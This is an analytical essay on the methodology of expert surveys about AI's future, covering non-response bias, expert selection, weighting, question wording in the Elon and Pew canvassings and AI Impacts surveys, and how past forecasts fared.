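Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, the limits are almost useless. Of those who answered, 82% expected AI to play a much larger role within ten years, but the share of the whole list who expected this could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. The extremes are absurd, since they require every non-respondent to disagree or every one to agree, but a reader has to use judgment to decide where between them the true share lies.

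The statistician Xiao-Li Meng wrote the same error in a different form. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, proved that it always equals

*r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × σ

Here *r* is the correlation, across everyone on the list, between answering and holding the opinion. It is zero if the two are unrelated and positive if those who hold the opinion are more likely to answer. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the opinion, a measure of how much people differ. For a yes-or-no question that divides the list evenly, σ is 0.5.

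The two formulas agree because each gives the error as the covariance between answering and opinion, divided by *f*. That covariance equals both *f*(1 − *f*)(*A* − *B*) and *r* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × σ. Meng's form is useful because it separates the quality of the selection (*r*) from the quantity of data (*f*) and the difficulty of the problem (σ).

For 386 replies from 4,000 people, an even split and *r* = 0.05, the error is

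0.05 × √(0.9035/0.0965) × 0.5 ≈ 0.076

or about 7.6 percentage points. A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible. In this case it means that 11% of those who hold the opinion reply, against 8% of those who don't, a difference that no organiser would notice.

Meng also asked how large a simple random sample would have the same typical error, which he called the effective sample size. It is approximately

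*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/*r*²

For the canvassing, this comes to 0.107 × 400, or about 43 random respondents. Treating the 386 replies as a random sample would give a typical error of 2.5 points, a third of the real one. If people worried about AI were twice as likely to reply as others, *r* would be about 0.11, the error would be nearly 17 points, and the 386 replies would be equivalent to only nine random respondents.

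Calculating *r* requires information from outside the sample, such as an election result, because everyone in the sample answered. The value 0.05 is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for Elon's canvassings.

It is also a mistake to apply an *r* that is plausible for one population to another. Suppose the decision-maker wants to know what 100,000 AI researchers around the world think, not what the 4,000 people on Elon's list think. With *r* still at 0.05, the formula gives an error of 40 points, which would mean that 90% of respondents held an opinion that only half the field holds. That is mathematically possible but hardly plausible. The largest possible *r* also shrinks as the sample becomes a smaller share of the population. Under the limits Meng gives, *r* cannot exceed about 0.06 for a sample of 386 people out of 100,000 when opinion is evenly split.

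It makes more sense to start from the difference between respondents and everyone else, which was about 8.5 points in the original example. If it were the same for the 100,000 researchers, the error would rise only slightly, to 8.4 points, and *r* would fall to about 0.01. But the difference would probably change too, because people on Elon's list are unlikely to think exactly like researchers the organisers have never heard of.

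### More replies do not solve the problem

If people who answer differ in opinion from those who don't, a larger sample mostly makes people more confident in the wrong answer. Meng calculated that with a correlation of just 0.05 between answering and opinion, replies from half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be worth no more than replies from 400 randomly chosen voters.

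The best-known demonstration comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared two very large surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose. One, run by Carnegie Mellon University researchers with Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. The other, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, had about 75,000. By the end of May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was 70% when the official figure was 53%, as Harvard (2021) reported, and the Census Bureau's estimate was 14 points too high. According to *Causal Modeling to Mitigate Selection Bias and Unmeasured Confounding*, a much smaller survey by Axios and Ipsos was only 5 points too high.

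A random sample of nine people would typically be off by about 17 points. The comparison is particularly relevant because both large surveys began with better lists than Elon's. Facebook drew random samples of its users, and the Census Bureau used its own list of addresses. But most of the people they contacted did not answer, and those who did were more likely to have had the vaccine.

Surveys in Germany were inaccurate too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German estimates of the vaccination rate among adults under 60 with a benchmark. For 29 of them, the difference was too large to be explained by chance, and the median error was 9.8 percentage points. Vaccination is also a relatively easy subject to survey, since people know whether they have been vaccinated and officials keep records, whereas no such records exist of what AI experts believe.

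Meng's formula assumes that people's recorded answers are true, and *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the analysis by Bradley and colleagues, objects that it leaves out survey errors other than biased sampling. The reply also argues that a survey may still be good for tracking trends when its overall percentages are wrong. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) similarly concludes that such surveys, used with care, may reveal relative patterns. For instance, if a survey is ten points too high every month, the change from one month to the next will still be right.

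That defence does not work well for changes between Elon's canvassings, because the organisers keep changing the list and the questions. The German results also show that a bias can change within a year. Seven of the eight earliest surveys underestimated vaccination, while most of the significant errors overall were overestimates.

Comparisons within one canvassing are safer. In 2025 the same people expected AI to harm deep thinking more than curiosity. If pessimists were generally more likely to reply, that would have affected both answers, so the order of the two is more trustworthy than either percentage. The exception would be if people particularly worried about deep thinking were especially likely to reply.

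### The answer depends on which experts one asks

Even if everyone on a list replies, the results depend on who was chosen for it. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom showed how much this choice matters in 2012 and 2013, when they put the same questions to four groups. One question was how likely human-level machine intelligence was to turn out extremely badly for humanity in the long run, to the point of existential catastrophe.

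| Group | Replies | Average probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The average for all respondents was 18%, but 42% of them were people at the conferences on general intelligence. That group was the most worried and the most likely to reply. Giving the four groups equal weight would lower the average to 14%. Neither figure is the view of "AI experts", because both depend on which groups the researchers chose to survey. The results are also too old to show what anyone thinks now. Later researchers have often used a single definition of an expert, as in the AI Impacts surveys, which go to authors at major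 machine-learning conferences.

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences for the Pew Research Center. The conferences covered business, ethics and government as well as technical research. The team identified 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States, found email addresses for 7,933 of them, and had 1,013 completed forms by the end of October 2024. The team could calculate a real response rate, 12%, because it knew whom it had asked and did not rely on forwarded links.

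The first few hundred invitations brought very few replies, so the team waited for the autumn term, rewrote the invitation to stress the topic's importance, and offered a $25 gift card after testing whether payment helped. The new wording may have attracted people with strong feelings about AI, while the gift card probably brought in some who cared less.

The Pew Research Center also asked 5,410 randomly recruited American adults many of the same questions in August 2024. One question, whether people felt more excited or more concerned, closely resembles one in Pew's early 2023 canvassing with Elon University.

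| Group | More excited than concerned | More concerned than excited | Equally excited and concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvassing respondents, early 2023 | 18% | 37% | 42% |
| AI conference authors and presenters, 2024 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| US adults, 2024 | 11% | 51% | 38% |

On this question the canvassing respondents were much closer to the public than to the conference authors. Concern led excitement by 19 points in the canvassing and by 40 among the public, while excitement led concern by 32 among the conference authors. If Pew had sent the canvassing to a different list, a headline about what "experts" feel could have been almost the opposite.

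Differences between the questions account for some of this. The question in Pew's 2024 surveys was about the growing use of AI in daily life, while the canvassing question was about all the changes in digital technology that respondents foresaw by 2035. The canvassing question also had two extra answer options, came directly after a question about the "most harmful or menacing" changes ahead, and was asked more than a year earlier. None of this applies to the comparison between conference authors and the public, who answered the same question in the same year and still differed by 36 points in the share who were mainly excited.

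A survey that Elon University commissioned in July 2025 is a better match for the canvassings. SSRS, a research firm, asked 1,005 adults from a randomly recruited panel about the same 12 human traits that Elon had asked its experts about six months earlier. Both groups leaned negative on nine of them, including individual agency, and differed only on curiosity, decision-making and creativity, where the experts were more hopeful.

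Pew's expert survey contains a similar sign of agreement. The conference authors were far more positive about AI in general than the public, but 57% of them wanted more control over how it is used in their lives, compared with 55% of the public. Wanting more control over AI in one's own life is very different from predicting that humanity will lose its agency, but the result suggests that the concern is not confined to people who respond to Elon's canvassings. 20% of the conference authors and 35% of the public thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause "major harm to humans" over the next 20 years. The question did not distinguish between sudden and gradual harm, so the answers don't help the decision-maker choose between them.

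Conference authors are not a neutral standard for judging everyone else. In Pew's sample, 40% were students, 79% were under 45 and 74% were men. Working on AI may make people better informed about it, or the field may attract people who were already optimistic. Which experts are most suitable also depends on the question. A machine-learning researcher may know more about whether a system could deceive its overseers, while a specialist in public administration may know more about how officials lose the skill to overrule it. The decision-maker needs both kinds of expert, but neither Elon nor Pew has published separate results for either group.

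### Can weighting repair the sample?

Pollsters often correct an unbalanced sample by weighting it, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. If women make up half of a population but a quarter of a sample, each woman's answer counts double and each man's counts for two-thirds. This removes the bias only if the women who answered think like the women who did not, and the same is true of the men.

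Pew's expert survey shows why weighting might matter. Among the conference authors, 63% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36% of women. The overall figure was 56%, but it would drop to about 50% if men and women were weighted equally. The right weights are unknown, because no one knows the true share of women among AI experts. Brian Kennedy explains in Pew Research Center's *Why and how we compared the public's views of artificial intelligence* that Pew therefore left the results unweighted and said that they represent only the people who answered.

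Pew nevertheless published a margin of error of 3.1 points for these experts, which is odd because the team invited everyone whose address it could find rather than drawing a random sample. The margin makes sense only if those who answered were effectively a random selection from the list. With *r* = 0.05 and an even split, the error would be nearly 7 points, and the 1,013 experts would be as informative as about 55 randomly chosen ones, only slightly more than the 43 for Elon's 386. Pew's main advantage is that other researchers could rebuild its list and check who is on it.

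Weighting can also fail when the population is well known. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, examined a poll of 60,000 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. The pollsters had chosen respondents from an online panel to match the adult population on characteristics such as gender and race. The matched sample still underestimated Donald Trump's share of the vote in many states. In California, the estimate from 4,035 respondents was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 13. This effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in every state, although the number of respondents ranged from 85 to 4,222.

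Chooi reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5 by assuming that Trump voters were as reluctant to respond in 2024 as in 2016, when a similar poll had made the same mistake. The method depends on having an earlier result to learn from and on people's habits staying much the same. Elon's organisers have no equivalent of an election result to show what the people on their list believed, so they cannot estimate the size of the bias this way.

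Choosing what to weight by would also be difficult. Occupation and country are easy to record, but interest in the social effects of AI probably has more influence on who replies, and nobody knows how common that interest is among experts. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out that the usual formula for effective sample size after weighting does not account for remaining selection bias. A weighted canvassing could therefore have a large effective sample size and still be badly wrong.

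Professional guidance is cautious for much the same reason. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main professional body for American pollsters, concluded in 2013 that anyone who generalises from a non-probability sample is relying on a statistical model and should explain its assumptions. The association also discourages pollsters from reporting an ordinary margin of sampling error for such samples, and Elon's recent reports do not give one.

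A low response rate alone doesn't make a survey worthless. Counting refusals at every stage, only about 3% of the people Pew tried to recruit for its panel of American adults answered the August 2024 survey. But Pew began with a random sample of addresses, and it could weight the answers by age, education, party and other characteristics for which good national figures exist. Non-response can still bias such a survey, but pollsters have much more information to correct for it than they would in an opt-in canvassing of experts.

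A follow-up survey of non-respondents would be more useful than weighting, and Elon could run one at modest cost. The organisers could choose 200 non-respondents at random and persuade as many as possible to answer two questions, by telephoning or paying them. If most agreed, their answers would give a direct estimate of *B*, the missing number in the first formula. Suppose 60% of the original respondents and 45% of the follow-up group expected a loss of agency. The estimate for the whole list would be 0.0965 × 60 + 0.9035 × 45, or about 46%. This would still describe only Elon's list, but it would be much better than a guess.

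### The reply that nobody claimed to represent anyone

Anderson and Rainie could answer most of this with their own caveat. The 2022 report states especially clearly that the results were "not projectable to any population" beyond the people who answered. If the canvassing only records what 386 people think, those who did not reply are irrelevant and there is no sampling error. This is a fair defence of the organisers' honesty.

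However, it does not help a reader who wants to use the percentages as evidence. These 386 people's answers matter to the decision-maker only if they indicate what a wider group of well-informed people think, or what AI will do.

Another defence is that self-selection may improve the sample. The people who have thought longest about AI and society are probably more likely to reply, while many of those who ignore the email may have little to say. The replies could then be unrepresentative of the people invited and still be closer to the truth than a representative sample would be. But knowledge and worry can both lead someone to answer, and the replies alone don't show which mattered more. The organisers could ask respondents how much work they have done on the subject and publish separate results for those who have done the most. If these specialists were as worried as the other respondents,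 it would be harder to dismiss the result as the opinion of people who replied mainly because they were worried.

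## Checking what was asked and how

Even if everyone invited to a survey replied, their answers would still depend on the wording of the questions. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a large wording effect in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked the same question about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should have been close together.

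A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, answer options or order of the questions rather than by a change in what people believe. Six kinds are worth checking for in any report on the future of AI.

| What to look for | Why it matters | A real case |
|---|---|---|
| A leading preamble | People read a vivid version of one view just before they answer | Before the 2022 question on human control, respondents read about a worry that people would hand over life-and-death decisions |
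| Two claims in one item | Nobody can tell which claim an answer refers to | Grace and colleagues asked about human extinction and severe disempowerment together |
| Missing options | People with other views have to choose an answer that does not fit | The 2022 question allowed only "yes" or "no" |
| Hope mixed with expectation | A wish can count as a forecast | The Pew Research Center reported the "yes" answers in 2022 as what people "hope or expect" |
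| Order | Earlier questions bring some ideas to mind and not others | In 2026, respondents considered eight dimensions of resilience before they wrote about AI |
| The format of a probability | The same belief can produce different numbers | AI researchers gave dates twice as far away when they had to work from fixed years |

A reader who finds one of these in a questionnaire still has to go through the item in detail to judge whether the result is wrong, and in which direction it is likely to be wrong.

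### The 2022 question about human control

In the summer 2022 canvassing, 56% of respondents expected that AI systems would not be designed for easy human control. Before answering, respondents read an introductory text, which the Pew Research Center published in full. It first praised what technology had done for human capabilities, then stated as fact that people were "outsourcing some decision-making and autonomy to digital tools". It then described some people's worry that humans will "turn the keys to nearly everything" over to technology, and others' argument that designers will include more human input, so that people stay in charge of the choices that matter most to them.

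This is more balanced than it looks when someone quotes only the "some worry" sentence, because each side gets a sentence. But the worry is much more memorable, and Pew's own introduction to the method includes a version of it without the reply.

The question probably affected the result more. A "yes" meant that designers would allow for human control, that this control would be easy, and that it would cover most of the relevant decisions. Suppose a respondent thought each of these was 75% likely, independently of the others. The chance of all three would be 0.75³, or about 42%, so the respondent could honestly answer "no" despite being fairly optimistic about every part. The three are probably positively correlated, which would make the effect smaller.

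The question also set no baseline. Someone who thought that people had little control over the algorithms of 2022 could answer "no" while expecting no further loss, or even a slight improvement. A "yes" doesn't necessarily mean that people will keep their agency, either. The office workers in Alf Rehn's essay approve everything by default, but they could reject any draft, so the design of their AI system leaves them in control.

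Respondents had no middle option and could not say that they were unsure. All 540 chose a side, with about 302 saying "no" and 238 saying "yes". If 33 people had switched from "no" to "yes", the majority would have gone the other way. In the 2025 canvassing, which offered other options, 44% expected mostly harm to individual agency, 29% expected mostly benefit, and 27% took neither side. Dividing that 27% equally would give 57.5% and 42.5%, very close to the 2022 result. The two questions differ in several ways, so the match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows how a forced choice can turn a minority view into a majority one.

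Pew reported that 56% "selected" the negative option and that 44% "hope or expect" the positive one, but the positive option was worded only as a prediction that AI systems "WILL" be designed to give people easy control. Perhaps the written replies showed that some of the people who chose it were being hopeful. If a quarter of the 44% were hoping rather than predicting, only 33% expected people to have easy control, and the published figures understate the pessimism. The item's other faults mostly exaggerate that pessimism.

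The organisers then asked respondents to write about why humans would or would not be "in control of important decision-making" in 2035. They did not mention design or ease, and they also suggested writing about which decisions "should" require human input, which is a request for advice. Because the percentage and the essays answer related but different questions, quoting an essay to explain the 56% can be misleading.

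### The 2026 prompt and the absent catastrophe

Anderson's contrast between sudden catastrophe and gradual loss rests on the 2026 essays, so the essay prompt matters more than any closed question. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's prompt, people who did not expect AI to play a much larger role had only to explain why. Everyone else got five questions: how individuals and societies might respond to the change, what capacities "we must cultivate to ensure effective resilience", what practices and resources would help, what actions "we must take right now", and what vulnerabilities and coping strategies would emerge.

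Anyone who answered those questions as written would almost have to say that people need to act now to become more resilient, which is roughly the report's headline. The essays may contain excellent advice on building resilience, but they are poor evidence that the writers would have put it first if the organisers had simply asked what should be done about AI.

The order of the questions may have steered respondents in the same direction. Before writing their essays, they answered a question about eight "dimensions" of resilience. Each came with a sentence about what humans "must" do, such as keep improving their own thinking, cope with stress, retain their independent judgment or be ready to change careers. The Center acknowledges that this material "might have been on their minds" as they wrote.

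All eight dimensions describe what people should do while living alongside AI. The last one mentions governance, but neither the dimensions nor the other closed questions about AI mention a system that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon. The whole questionnaire describes a gradual process that people live through.

This is a serious problem for an alignment researcher choosing between work on sudden and gradual dangers, because the small number of essays on catastrophe is weak evidence of how many experts fear one. Even if most of the invited experts privately considered a sudden catastrophe the greater danger, when asked which coping strategies to teach they would write mainly about judgment, education and institutions, because there isn't much to say about coping with extinction. If they considered gradual loss the greater danger, they would write much the same essays,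 perhaps with more conviction.

Respondents also went beyond the prompt. Nearly all of the eight dimensions were about individuals, but, as Rainie said, people insisted on writing about institutions. Several also wrote about catastrophe unprompted. In the chapter on agency, at least four of the 32 essay titles refer to disaster or extinction, including those by Krueger and Samin and one by the internet pioneer Srinivasan Ramani, who calls AI "the surest way to a global catastrophe humanity has so far invented". Severin Field, a doctoral student at a cybersecurity laboratory, warns that humans could fall so far behind AI that they "lose via natural selection". An essay that departs from the prompt is better evidence of what its writer cares about than one that follows it. But four titles are not enough to estimate how many others would have written about catastrophe in reply to an open question.

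Anderson's worry about agency therefore deserves more weight than the claim that the central risk is not a single catastrophe. The worry has some support from elsewhere, including the 2025 question on individual agency and Pew's survey of AI conference authors. The canvassing doesn't support the claim about catastrophe, because the organisers never asked anyone to compare the two risks.

### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

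AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has done more than most to measure how its own wording affects answers. Katja Grace has led its survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey is the latest with published results. The 2024 results were still "coming soon" when Grace defended the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

For that edition, the team looked for everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It found contact details for about 20,000 people and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. In 2022 it had contacted people who had published at only two of the conferences, and 738 replied, a response rate of 17%. In the 2023 invitation, the team described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special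 reason to open it. It also sent several reminders and paid respondents, typically $50 each.

Before the survey, the team watched test respondents think aloud about what the questions meant. Each person in the survey saw only some of the questions, and a computer often chose at random which version of a question they got. This random assignment is the design's great strength, because any difference between versions that is too large to be luck must come from the wording. Elon gives everyone the same prompt, so nobody can tell how much the wording affected the answers.

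The most widely reported finding is the median answer of 5% for the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The word "or" is a serious drawback for someone choosing between sudden and gradual dangers, because it combines an outcome most people imagine as sudden with one that could take generations. Grace accepts that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, and thinks there is some evidence that the share is low.

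The team tried two other versions of this question. One added a limit of 100 years, and the other specified the cause as humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The share of people who gave a probability of at least 10% was 47% for the general version, 41% with the time limit and 51% with the specified cause. It is odd that the last figure is higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe. A difference of four points between random groups of this size could be chance. But it doubled the median, from 5% to 10%, and reporting this as a doubling of the estimated risk would be correct but very misleading, since people favour round numbers and the share choosing 10% or above had only risen to slightly more than half.

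Another part of the survey is closer to the alignment researcher's question. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 participants how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Ranked by extreme concern, a powerful AI system with badly set goals causing a catastrophe came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals becoming powerful and reducing people's role in decisions came tenth. This is the opposite of Anderson's order, and it comes from different experts who were given a different list.

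This is limited evidence too, because manipulation of public opinion came second and authoritarian control of populations third, and both could count as a loss of human agency. And as Grace and colleagues point out, "concern" may mean that a scenario is likely, that it would be disastrous, or both. Still, asking people to rate named scenarios gives sudden catastrophe a chance to appear in the results, and the 2026 canvassing didn't give it one.

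### Tasks, jobs and dates

The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and occupations has exceeded sixty years in every published edition of the survey. The two definitions are very similar, since both require machines to work unaided, do better than human workers and cost less. Respondents should consider what is feasible, not what society adopts, and ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. If machines can do every task, they can do every occupation, so the date for occupations should be the same or earlier, but respondents put it 69 years later.

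Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates for tasks and occupations differ. One possibility is that respondents think of a job as more than its tasks, perhaps because someone has to coordinate them and take responsibility. Another is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. This may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations. Also, only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The gap may therefore have several causes.

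The format of the answers mattered too. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that machines will be able to do every task within *t* years. Half of the participants gave *F* for fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The other half gave the number of years until *F* would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A perfectly consistent person would describe the same curve in either format.

| Format | Years until a 50% chance that machines can do every task | Approximate date |
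|---|---|---|
| Fixed years, people give probabilities | 34 | 2057 |
| Fixed probabilities, people give years | 17 | 2040 |
| Both groups combined | 24 | 2047 |

The published date of 2047 blends the two formats, and using only one would have moved it by seven or ten years, depending on which. The date also depends on how analysts turn each person's three answers into a complete curve and then combine thousands of curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that these steps require several judgments. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard type of curve, to each set of answers and averaged the curves.

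Forecasts from the two formats differed by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023. That movement is still informative because the team used both formats in both years, so their effects should largely cancel out. When the questions stay the same, changes over time are usually more reliable than the forecast dates. The dates are now too old to use as forecasts.

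### The critics and the replies

Several AI researchers objected to the 2023 survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them took an "existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some required him to assume machines would one day outdo people at every task. That assumption seems to have made little difference to the answers. The median was 5% for a question about "extremely bad" outcomes that included the assumption, and 5% or 10% for the three questions about extinction or disempowerment, which did not.

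Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without giving a mechanism. The version of the question about losing control of AI partly addresses this complaint because it names a cause, and people gave slightly higher probabilities when they saw it. But it does not explain how losing control would lead to extinction, so his complaint still has some merit.

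Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, criticised the sample because it included none of the main conferences on AI ethics, even though the team had added four venues since 2022. She also suspected that senior people with too much email would be less likely to reply, as she had been herself. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability people gave to extremely bad outcomes. They also found that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions, but that comparison can't show what ethics specialists think, because the survey mostly missed them.

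Another complaint was that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and gives a lot of attention to the risk of extinction from AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who also wrote for the 2026 canvassing, told Scientific American that some people in AI were uneasy about the movement's influence on the field. Grace replies that this kind of work is easy to fund, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. The team has published the questions and the anonymised data, so readers don't have to rely on her assurances.

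The most important objection is that worried researchers may have been more likely to answer, but AI Impacts has good evidence against a large effect. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little still gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

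Like Dietterich, about 15% of the people who saw the questions left without answering any. Of those who stayed, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Even if everyone who left would have given less than 5%, the share would fall only to about 49% (0.85 × 58%), and the median would drop to just below 5%.

People who never opened the survey are harder to account for. In the published results, 38% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 10%. If such people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the share among all those invited would be 23%. A comment on the forum post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* argues that an effect this large would be surprising, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. This seems right, although nobody has measured the effect directly.

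Dietterich also doubted that many respondents had done a careful risk analysis before answering. Grace largely agrees, and recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates. In the survey's defence, she says it disproved a common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction.

### Percentages and odds

A 5% estimate of the chance of extinction may partly reflect how the question was asked. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and score predictions, asked American college graduates about the risk of extinction by 2100 in two ways. When people answered in percentages, the median for extinction from any cause was 5%. When they filled in the blank in "1 in X", after seeing examples such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. For extinction caused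 by AI, the median in this second format was 1 in 30 million. Grace and colleagues cite this experiment as an extreme example of framing, and describe the two sets of answers on AI as nearly six orders of magnitude apart.

The experiment introduced the odds and the examples together, so it cannot show which had the greater effect. It is also unclear which answer is closer to what respondents believed. Asking for a percentage may lead people to choose a whole number between 1 and 99, so that "very unlikely" comes out as 5%. Giving examples of tiny risks may likewise lead them to give tiny numbers. Many respondents probably had no definite figure in mind until someone asked for one.

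Grace doubts that this explains the 5% in her survey. She argues that a researcher who meant one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would have put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Those who had thought most about the subject, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. She also knows of only one experiment that has found such a large effect. These points are reasonable, but the first assumes that researchers were rounding a precise belief, and some may have used 5% as a vague way to say "unlikely". A survey could easily settle the matter by giving half of the researchers the "1 in X" version, with and without the examples.

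For now, answers in the low percentages show little more than that respondents do not dismiss the danger. It would be unwise to multiply 5% by the world's population and treat the result as an expected number of deaths.

### A careful panel makes a mistake

The Forecasting Research Institute takes great care over questions, but it still made a mistake in 2025 with its monthly panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It gave panelists three long descriptions of how capable AI might be at the end of 2030, one each for slow, moderate and rapid progress. It then asked what percentage of the panelists would choose each description, at that time, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

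An expected share of votes is not a probability. Let *q* be a panelist's probability of rapid progress, *a* the share of the panel expected to choose "rapid" if it happens, and *b* the share expected to choose it if it does not. The panelist's best estimate of the average share is

*s* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*, so *q* = (*s* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*)

Let *a* be the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if it were right, and *b* the share that would choose it if it were wrong. If the panel always recognised rapid progress correctly, *a* would be 1 and *b* would be 0, so the expected share choosing "rapid", *s*, would equal the probability that it is right, *q*. But if *a* were 80% and *b* were 15%, an expected share of 23% would imply a probability of only 12%. If the panel were very reluctant to choose "rapid", with *a* at 60% and *b* at 2%, the same share would imply a probability of 36%.

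Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, noticed the error, and the institute corrected it. A comment below the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, quotes the new wording: the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This is accurate but doesn't tell readers what they wanted to know. Some panelists probably misread the question and gave their own probability, as at least one has said he did, so the intended answer can't be recovered from the results.

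The critics also complained that there was no option for less progress than in the slow scenario, which included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. The institute replied that "best match" covers this, since someone who expected less would still find the slow scenario closest. It had a good reason for the unusual question, because it can score the forecasts by counting the panelists' votes in 2030, whereas nobody can say objectively whether progress was "rapid". But this approach also made the question harder to understand. This was only one of 18 questions in the report, and the institute corrected the text within weeks.

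### Rewriting the question

The best way to judge a headline is to rewrite the question behind it in neutral terms and consider whether the answers would still support the headline. For the 2022 question, this means removing the preamble, separating design from outcome and adding a comparison with the present. It might become: "Compared with today, how much control will most people have in 2035 over decisions in their lives that involve AI?" The answers would run from "much more" to "much less", with "about the same" in the middle and "not sure" at the end.

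The 2025 question on individual agency is a fair approximation to this. Only 44% of respondents expected mostly harm, so the result doesn't support a headline that most experts expect people to lose control. It probably does support one saying that more experts expect harm than benefit, as long as the headline refers only to those who answered.

The 2026 essay prompt could become "What effects of AI over the next twenty years, good or bad, matter most to you, and why?" Respondents should see it before any question that mentions resilience. The organisers could then ask directly whether a sudden disaster involving AI or a gradual loss of people's control over their lives is likely to do more harm by 2045. They would need to show the two in random order and offer "both about equally", "neither" and "not sure". They should also let people say that the two have the same cause, as Stiennon's essay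 implies.

Under the new prompt, fewer respondents would probably call for a resilience infrastructure, since fewer would think of the word "resilience" unaided. Concern about agency would probably remain common. It is unclear whether the contrast with a single catastrophe would persist, so an alignment researcher should not rely on it until someone has asked.

Elon could test the effect of the new prompt in its next round by sending the old prompt to a random half of its list and the new one to the other half. If people saw the prompt only after agreeing to take part, both halves would have the same kind of volunteers, so the comparison would work even with an opt-in sample. With 386 replies, or 193 in each half, a difference of more than about ten percentage points on a closed question would be too large to attribute to chance. For the essays, with about 125 in each half, the threshold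 would be about twelve points.

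## How past canvassings turned out

A flawed questionnaire can still produce good forecasts, and some of the canvassings' forecasts can now be checked. The organisers have reviewed their own record once, in *Predicting the Internet* (Vogels, Rainie and Anderson, 2020), which looked back at what respondents between 2005 and 2011 had expected of life in 2020. In the news release, Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020), Rainie called most of the predictions "striking in their accuracy". The review gives that claim much less support than the quotation suggests.

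### The organisers' review of 2020

The review covers eight topics. The largest majority, 81%, agreed that the internet would have enhanced human intelligence by 2020, and 72% expected online cooperation to make governments, companies and other institutions significantly more efficient and responsive. Most of the other majorities were narrow. Of those who answered, 56% rejected the statement that the internet would have made people much more tolerant, and 57% rejected the statement that English would displace other languages online. Cheap mobile service for everyone was expected by 56%, and the same share expected the line between work and personal time to fade. Two statements about virtual and augmented reality drew 56% and 55% agreement, and 51% thought technology firms would shield users from governments.

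Vogels and colleagues discussed each topic in a few paragraphs, without a scoring rule, and reached a clear verdict on only some topics. They called the prediction about work "indisputably true", wrote that virtual and augmented reality had fallen short, and said that the rejection of English was "somewhat accurate, but with large caveats". On intelligence and institutions, they only described evidence on both sides.

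The organisers also chose which predictions to examine, and they don't explain the choice. The four canvassings put 33 scenarios, or pairs of opposing scenarios, about 2020 to respondents, and the review uses nine of them. The organisers left out cloud computing, which spread much as most respondents had expected, so they probably didn't just pick successes. But nobody can work out a success rate for the series from these nine without knowing how they were chosen.

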